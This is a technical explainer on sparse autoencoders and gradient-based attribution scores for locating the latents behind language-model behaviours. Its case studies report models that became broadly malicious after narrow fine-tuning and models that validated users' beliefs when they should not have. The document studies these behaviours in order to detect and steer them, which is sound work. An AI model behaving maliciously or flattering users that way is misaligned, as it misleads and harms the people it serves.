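Both end-to-end versions account for the output with about half as many active latents as the standard SAE, or fewer. Giving the standard SAE more latents or twice the data did not noticeably narrow this gap. The end-to-end versions' decoder directions are less tightly clustered, which suggests less splitting. In automated tests, latents from the version with later layers scored at least as high for interpretability as standard ones. Training the end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

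Adjusting an existing dictionary may be enough to get much of the improvement in loss. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error, then briefly fine-tuned them on a mix of KL divergence and reconstruction error. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the reconstruction and the original activation. In most settings, it did as well as using the mixed objective throughout. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights, which can change them in only a few directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from a simple, correctable error in standard SAEs.

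### Whether loss-aware training finds the model's own units

Braun and colleagues argue that standard SAEs may learn more about the structure of the data than about the network's computation. An SAE has limited capacity, and training it to minimise reconstruction error does not favour the directions that affect the output. They also address an objection based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly.

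That is a good reason to want such a dictionary, but it doesn't show that its latents are the units the model uses. In the example at the start of this section, the output depends only on x_1 − x_2, so an SAE trained only on the output could reconstruct (1, 1) as (0, 0) or (5, 5) without changing any probability. Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. End-to-end SAEs trained only on KL divergence learned quite different latents from different seeds, and their reconstructions led to later-layer activations very different from the originals. Adding the penalty on later layers made the latents consistent across seeds and brought those activations much closer to the originals, so there is a considerably stronger case that this version's latents are the units the model uses.

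Steering experiments give conflicting evidence. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the directions of latents that were inactive in the text, and measured the change in the output. Among SAEs with about 30 active latents, latents from those trained only on KL divergence had the smallest effect. Standard latents also had more effect than those from the version with later layers, although the gap shrank for larger perturbations. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that training on KL divergence spreads the decoder directions more evenly through the space, including directions the model rarely uses. They caution that comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs then explain more of the output. Adding an inactive latent also measures the effect it could have, rather than its contribution to a prediction.

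Gradient SAEs did better on steering. Olmo and colleagues also address the concern, from Goodhart's law, that the selection rule merely produces latents with artificially large effects. They argue that if it did, its most effective latents would be stronger than any in a TopK SAE, but they are not. This is reasonable evidence against that kind of distortion, but the rule could still favour some arbitrary groupings of directions over others. It also selects latents partly by their absolute loss contribution, so large contributions among the active latents are not evidence that the dictionary is right.

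Tests that the training objective does not target are more informative, but their results are mixed. Karvonen compared SAEs on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes absorption and how selectively researchers can change one attribute of a concept. SAEs trained throughout on KL divergence and reconstruction error scored lower on several of these tests than standard SAEs, despite adding a similar amount of loss. Neither of Braun and colleagues' versions uses this objective. Karvonen notes that SAEs score higher on these tests when they separate concepts clearly, so an SAE that matched a more entangled computation inside the model might score badly.

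Latents that recur across seeds can still be arbitrary, because a training objective can favour the same arbitrary solution every time. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on large activations to GPT-2's TopK SAE, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Yet 73% of those top latents were still tiles, only partly aligned with PC1, and the number of such latents in each SAE rose from 65 to 1,307.

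## What a loss contribution says about behaviour

A loss contribution estimates how much one latent, active in one context, made one recorded continuation more or less likely. A behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is a tendency across many contexts and possible wordings. To learn about a behaviour, researchers have to choose which continuations to score and then intervene on the latents to test their effects.

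### One continuation in one context

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request. It gives probability 0.4 to "Sorry", 0.4 to "Unfortunately" and 0.2 to "Sure", and the first two words always begin a refusal. Two latents, a wording latent and a refusal latent, each have an activation of 1. The wording latent adds 1 to the logit of "Sorry" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Unfortunately". The refusal latent subtracts 1 from the logit of "Sure".

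| | Wording latent | Refusal latent |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the answer begins with "Sorry" | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Score if it begins with "Unfortunately" | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Score if it begins with "Sure" | 0 | +0.8 |
| Chance of a refusal after removing the latent | 86% | 60% |

If the recorded answer begins with "Sorry", the wording latent's score is five times the refusal latent's. But removing the wording latent makes refusals slightly more common than the original 80%, while removing the refusal latent makes them much rarer. The score measures support for the exact words in the recorded answer, and a latent can provide that support without making the behaviour more likely.

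An inactive latent scores zero against a zero baseline, even if its absence matters. For example, the model might refuse partly because nothing in the request suggests fiction. A latent for fiction would have made "Sure" more likely, but it is inactive, so it scores zero. A mean baseline helps only a little if the latent is rarely active, because its mean is then close to zero.

*What is Missing?* (2026) examines this problem in image networks, where a neuron can activate because a concept that would inhibit it is absent. Standard attributions on images of the neuron's target class miss most of this evidence because they can only highlight what is in the image. The paper instead computes attributions on other images that contain the inhibiting concept, which then receives a negative score. The equivalent for the fiction latent would be to score refusals on requests that do mention fiction.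 A negative score there would be worth investigating but would not be proof, because attributions are noisy.

The score also does not show what a latent represents or how the model computed its activation. The formula takes the activation as a number and uses no information about the other texts that activate the latent or the earlier layers that produced the activation. The score does not predict what would happen on another input either, because both the activation and the gradient can differ there. For example, a latent that supports a refusal in one conversation may oppose a refusal in another.

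### Rare behaviour in an average loss

Averaging over a large body of text covers more contexts, but it gives rare behaviour very little weight. Suppose one latent saves 5 nats on one token in a million. That is a large effect, enough to raise a token's probability from 0.6% to 90%. Another latent saves 0.01 nats on every tenth token, which raises each of those probabilities by about 1% of its value. Per token of text, the average savings are

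rare latent: 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats

common latent: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 nats

The common latent contributes 200 times as much to the average loss, although its effect on any single prediction is too small to notice. The rare latent matters far more to a developer if it controls whether the model gives instructions for a crime.

Averaging squared scores would put the rare latent ahead by a factor of 2.5. But this only works if the sample contains the rare token, and a random sample of 100,000 tokens has a 90% chance of not containing it.

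A larger sample would solve only part of the problem. Cross-entropy gives a one-nat reduction in loss the same weight on a comma as on the first word of a dangerous answer. Training text may also contain few examples of the situation in question, such as a user asking an assistant for medical advice. And any latent that helps the model predict the text lowers the loss, even if the text is a villain's dialogue and the latent also makes the model's own answers worse. Researchers studying a behaviour therefore need to select completions that show it.

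### Why comparing completions helps

A latent's scores on a prompt average to zero over the model's own completions, even if the latent strongly affects a behaviour. Separating the completions by behaviour prevents the positive and negative scores from cancelling.

Let P be the total probability that the model gives to completions with the behaviour. We sample completions to one prompt and score a latent at a token of that prompt, taking L as the total loss on the completion. Among completions with the behaviour, completion y has weight p_y/P. Since p_y times the derivative of ln p_y is the derivative of p_y, the expected scores are

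with the behaviour: −a_i ∂ln P/∂a_i

without the behaviour: −a_i ∂ln(1 − P)/∂a_i

Weighted by P and 1 − P, these add up to zero. If only 1% of completions show the behaviour, the average score among them is 99 times as large as the average among the rest, with the opposite sign. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

difference = −a_i × ∂ln(P/(1 − P))/∂a_i

The ratio P/(1 − P) is the odds of the behaviour. The difference, with its sign reversed, therefore estimates how far the log-odds would fall if the latent were removed. It measures the latent's support for the behaviour, averaged over the different ways the model might express it.

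In the refusal example, the wording latent's scores cancel among the refusals and its score for "Sure" is zero, so the difference is zero. The rise to 86% when we remove this latent is a higher-order effect. The refusal latent has a difference of −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0, and removing it lowers the log-odds of a refusal by exactly 1, which takes the probability from 80% to 60%.

For a single prompt, averaging only the completions with the behaviour would rank the latents in the same order as the subtraction does, because the two expected scores have the same ratio for every latent. The subtraction matters more when the completions are not a random sample from the model. If researchers keep only short completions, for example, latents that promote short answers will get negative scores in both groups, and the subtraction removes the part that the groups share.

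### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupré la Tour and Mossing's December 2025 study used this kind of comparison to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's models. It followed *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studied emergent misalignment, in which models become broadly malicious after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice.

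In the earlier study, researchers used 44 prompts to compare the average activation of 2.1 million SAE latents before and after the further training. They then steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 latents whose activation had increased, and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%. The most effective latent seemed to represent a toxic persona.

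Selecting latents by how much their activation changes between two models can include latents that do not cause the behaviour and miss some that do. The two models must also be closely related. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead scored latents in a single model, using pairs of completions to the same prompts, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. They averaged the difference in scores over the pairs and selected the 100 latents that most favoured the unwanted completions.

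In the first case study, the model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. Many of the top latents had decoder directions close to the output vectors for words obviously connected to misalignment. The first was close to "outrage", the second to "murdering" and the fourth to "fraudulent".

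The second case study concerned a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The study used 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions.

To test the latents separately, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each of them and sampled new completions. In the misalignment study, GPT-5 graded these completions. They steered the misaligned model against each latent's direction to see whether the behaviour became less common, and steered a separate, aligned model along it to see whether the behaviour appeared. They did the same with the top 100 latents by activation difference. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could increase or decrease the behaviour, and its latents changed the behaviour more on average.

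The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" latent, came first on the attribution list in both studies. Steering with it also increased each behaviour more than steering with any other latent on the two lists. Misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure is presumably in percentage points, because the aligned model had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering.

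They needed other evidence to choose that name. The output words closest to the feature's decoder direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The web texts that activate it most are long political arguments and emotional public commentary. Steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary answers, often with violent rhetoric. These descriptions overlap but differ, and the attribution score gives no basis for choosing among them.

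The steering test also helps identify latents that ranked highly by chance. Among 2 million latents with no real effect, about 60 would still score more than four standard errors above zero if the noise in the average over 35 pairs were normally distributed. Steering with such a latent would be unlikely to change newly sampled completions more than steering with a random one. Luck also doesn't easily explain why the same latent ranked first in two studies of different behaviours.

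But steering can push a latent far beyond the activations that the prompt produced, while the score estimates the effect of resetting those activations to the latent's average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report the result of resetting the provocative latent to its average and sampling again, which would test its contribution more directly.

### Whether steering reveals a cause

Steering shows that moving activations along a latent's direction can change the behaviour, but not that the latent normally produces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that adding a decoder direction may bypass the earlier computation that would normally activate the latent. A large enough push may also affect later layers in ways that the latent's ordinary values never do.

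Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested a latent for unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small open model. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found that this latent is more active on names the model does not recognise, and that steering with it makes the model decline to answer questions about them. Che and Li reproduced the steering effect on 400 questions about unknown entities, raising the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

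They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name. A value near the 95th percentile of its normal activations changed the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). The value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than any activation in the unedited runs, raised the share by 12 points. The published steering effect is 46 points, probably larger because that method also steers at every later token of the prompt.

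Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the latent's value from one question in each pair to the other. Copying it from the question with the behaviour into the one without it, which they call installation, reproduced 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer. Copying it in the other direction, which they call removal, eliminated 7% of that difference. With 148 pairs, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

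Removal is close to what a loss contribution estimates when the baseline comes from a paired text. Installation corresponds more closely to multiplying the gradient on the comparison text by the same difference in activation. The two need not agree. When Che and Li repeated the swaps with directions found by subtracting average activations on known entities from those on unknown ones, they got opposite results in two models:

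| Representation | Share of the difference reproduced by installation | Share eliminated by removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Unknown-entity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Unknown-entity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Installing the Llama direction almost fully reproduces the behaviour, but removing it changes little, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. A direction that can produce the behaviour could therefore have a small loss contribution.

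The last row shows that latents can pass both tests. Che and Li took these latents from Marks and colleagues' work on subject–verb agreement and tested them on new nouns. But this is a set of 147 latents at six places in a very small model, and the behaviour is a difference between two logits. The result is little evidence that a single latent would pass both tests for a complex behaviour such as misalignment.

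A failed steering test is not conclusive either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with each of three latents that seemed related to reasoning. One left accuracy on competition mathematics problems unchanged at 26.7%, and the others lowered it to 20% and 10%. The paper does not treat steering performance as a reliable sign of whether a latent encodes reasoning, citing earlier work in which simple wording changes improved scores on such benchmarks without engaging reasoning.

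### What could cause a completion and what did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish latents that could cause a completion from latents that did cause it. A large gradient can identify the first kind, but a latent must also be active to have caused the completion. To find the latents that did, they recommend scoring completions the model itself sampled. If someone else wrote the completion, the scores show which latents made it more or less likely, but nothing in the model caused it.

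"Did cause" is still a strong description of a first-order estimate. It is relative to a baseline, and it can be close to zero for latents that can substitute for each other or that support a completion the model is already nearly certain to give. Because their version uses projections, it can also assign a contribution to a latent that the encoder left inactive. Chance is also always part of the explanation for a sampled completion. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.02, the scores can help explain why the probability was 0.02 instead of 0.01, but not why that answer was sampled this time.

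Shu and colleagues presented GradSAE in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. GradSAE ranks the latents of an existing SAE by activation times gradient and, despite its name, does not train a new one.

Its advantage over ranking by activation held at other layers and in another model. Shu and colleagues removed the top-ranked half of the active latents and counted the answers that remained exactly right:

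| Model and layer | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, layer 9 | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, layer 20 | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, layer 31 | 69.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 65.7% | 48.6% |

Removing the lowest-ranked half left at least 96% of answers intact in every case, whichever ranking they used.

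The gradient also makes the ranking more specific to the question. Two questions about the same passage shared 90% of the latents in the top half when latents were ranked by activation, because most of the text was the same, but only 50% when they were ranked by activation times gradient.

Shu and colleagues then tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage. They removed the top latents for the question in the prompt and inserted the top latents for the other question, with their activations. With ten latents, the model gave the other question's answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they ranked by activation. With half of the active latents, the rates were 3.4% and 0.2%.

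Activation times gradient again did better, but replacing ten latents produced the intended new answer in only one case in twelve, whereas removing them destroyed about half of the answers. The model can need the high-scoring latents for an answer even when they are not enough to produce it.

### Recognising a concept and changing it

The gradient alone may be more useful for changing behaviour. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding a direction for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender or religion, using 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

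Each of their examples paired a context with two possible next words, such as "she" and "he". They subtracted one word's signal from the other's, then averaged the differences across examples to get a direction. They tried three signals: the activations after the word is added to the text, the gradient of the loss on the word with respect to the activations just before it, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's parameters. They also trained small encoder–decoder networks on the same signals as an alternative to averaging.

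Each direction received two scores. The detection score is the direction's worst result at distinguishing text with the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when the direction is strengthened or weakened. The strength of each intervention was limited so that a measure of the model's general language ability fell by no more than 1%.

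Directions from averaged activations worked best for detection, and those from parameter gradients for intervention. Averaged activation gradients scored about twice as high on intervention as averaged activations, even though both methods add a vector to the activations. This advantage largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all the layers instead of selecting the best one.

The two scores can diverge widely, as in a Gemma-2-2B task where the model reads a short list such as "k1 = red; k2 = blue" and has to recall the value for one of the keys. The activation direction had a detection score of 0.996 but changed the probability of the right value by an average of 0.3 percentage points. The activation-gradient direction had a slightly lower detection score, 0.960, and changed the probability by 34.7 points. But for gender in Mistral-7B, the activation direction had the larger effect,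 changing the probability by 37.6 points compared with 25.4 for the gradient direction.

Part of the difference may come from where the researchers measured the signals. An activation distinguishes "she" from "he" only after the word has appeared, but an intervention has to work before that. The gradient can distinguish them at the earlier position because it is computed from the loss, which depends on the candidate word. Researchers can check this explanation with SAE latents, which they can select at either position. Selecting them before the word raised their average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods' scores.

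That low score is for SAE latents that Drechsel and Herbold selected by how differently the latents activate on the two concepts. They did not test latents ranked by loss contribution. Their gradient directions also leave out the activation. The experiment therefore supports using gradients to find what could change a prediction, but it does not test whether activation times gradient finds what produced the prediction.

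Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested that more directly in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. They used SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks ranging from recalling capitals to simple arithmetic. For each latent, they predicted how setting it to zero would change the log-probability of the answer, and compared the prediction from the gradient with one from a linear regression of the log-probability on the latent's activation at the last token.

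When there was a change, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, while the regression did so in only 17–35%. The regression did worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the four models, roughly a third of the latents had almost no predicted effect, usually because they were never active at the last token. The gradient also predicted the size of the change better, but by a smaller margin, with an average error 11–30% lower than the regression's.

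Activations alone cannot show which latents affect the output, however much text researchers collect. Suppose two latents always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. The first will predict the output perfectly, yet changing it alone will not change the output. The observed activations are equally consistent with a model that uses only the first latent, but the gradients distinguish the two models.

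The gradient estimate became less reliable as the interventions got stronger. When Guo and colleagues steered a latent by its highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly every latent. At five times that amount, most effects differed from their estimates by more than 50%. A latent's score therefore does not reliably predict the effect of very strong steering, and that effect is also weak evidence about what the latent does at its normal activation.
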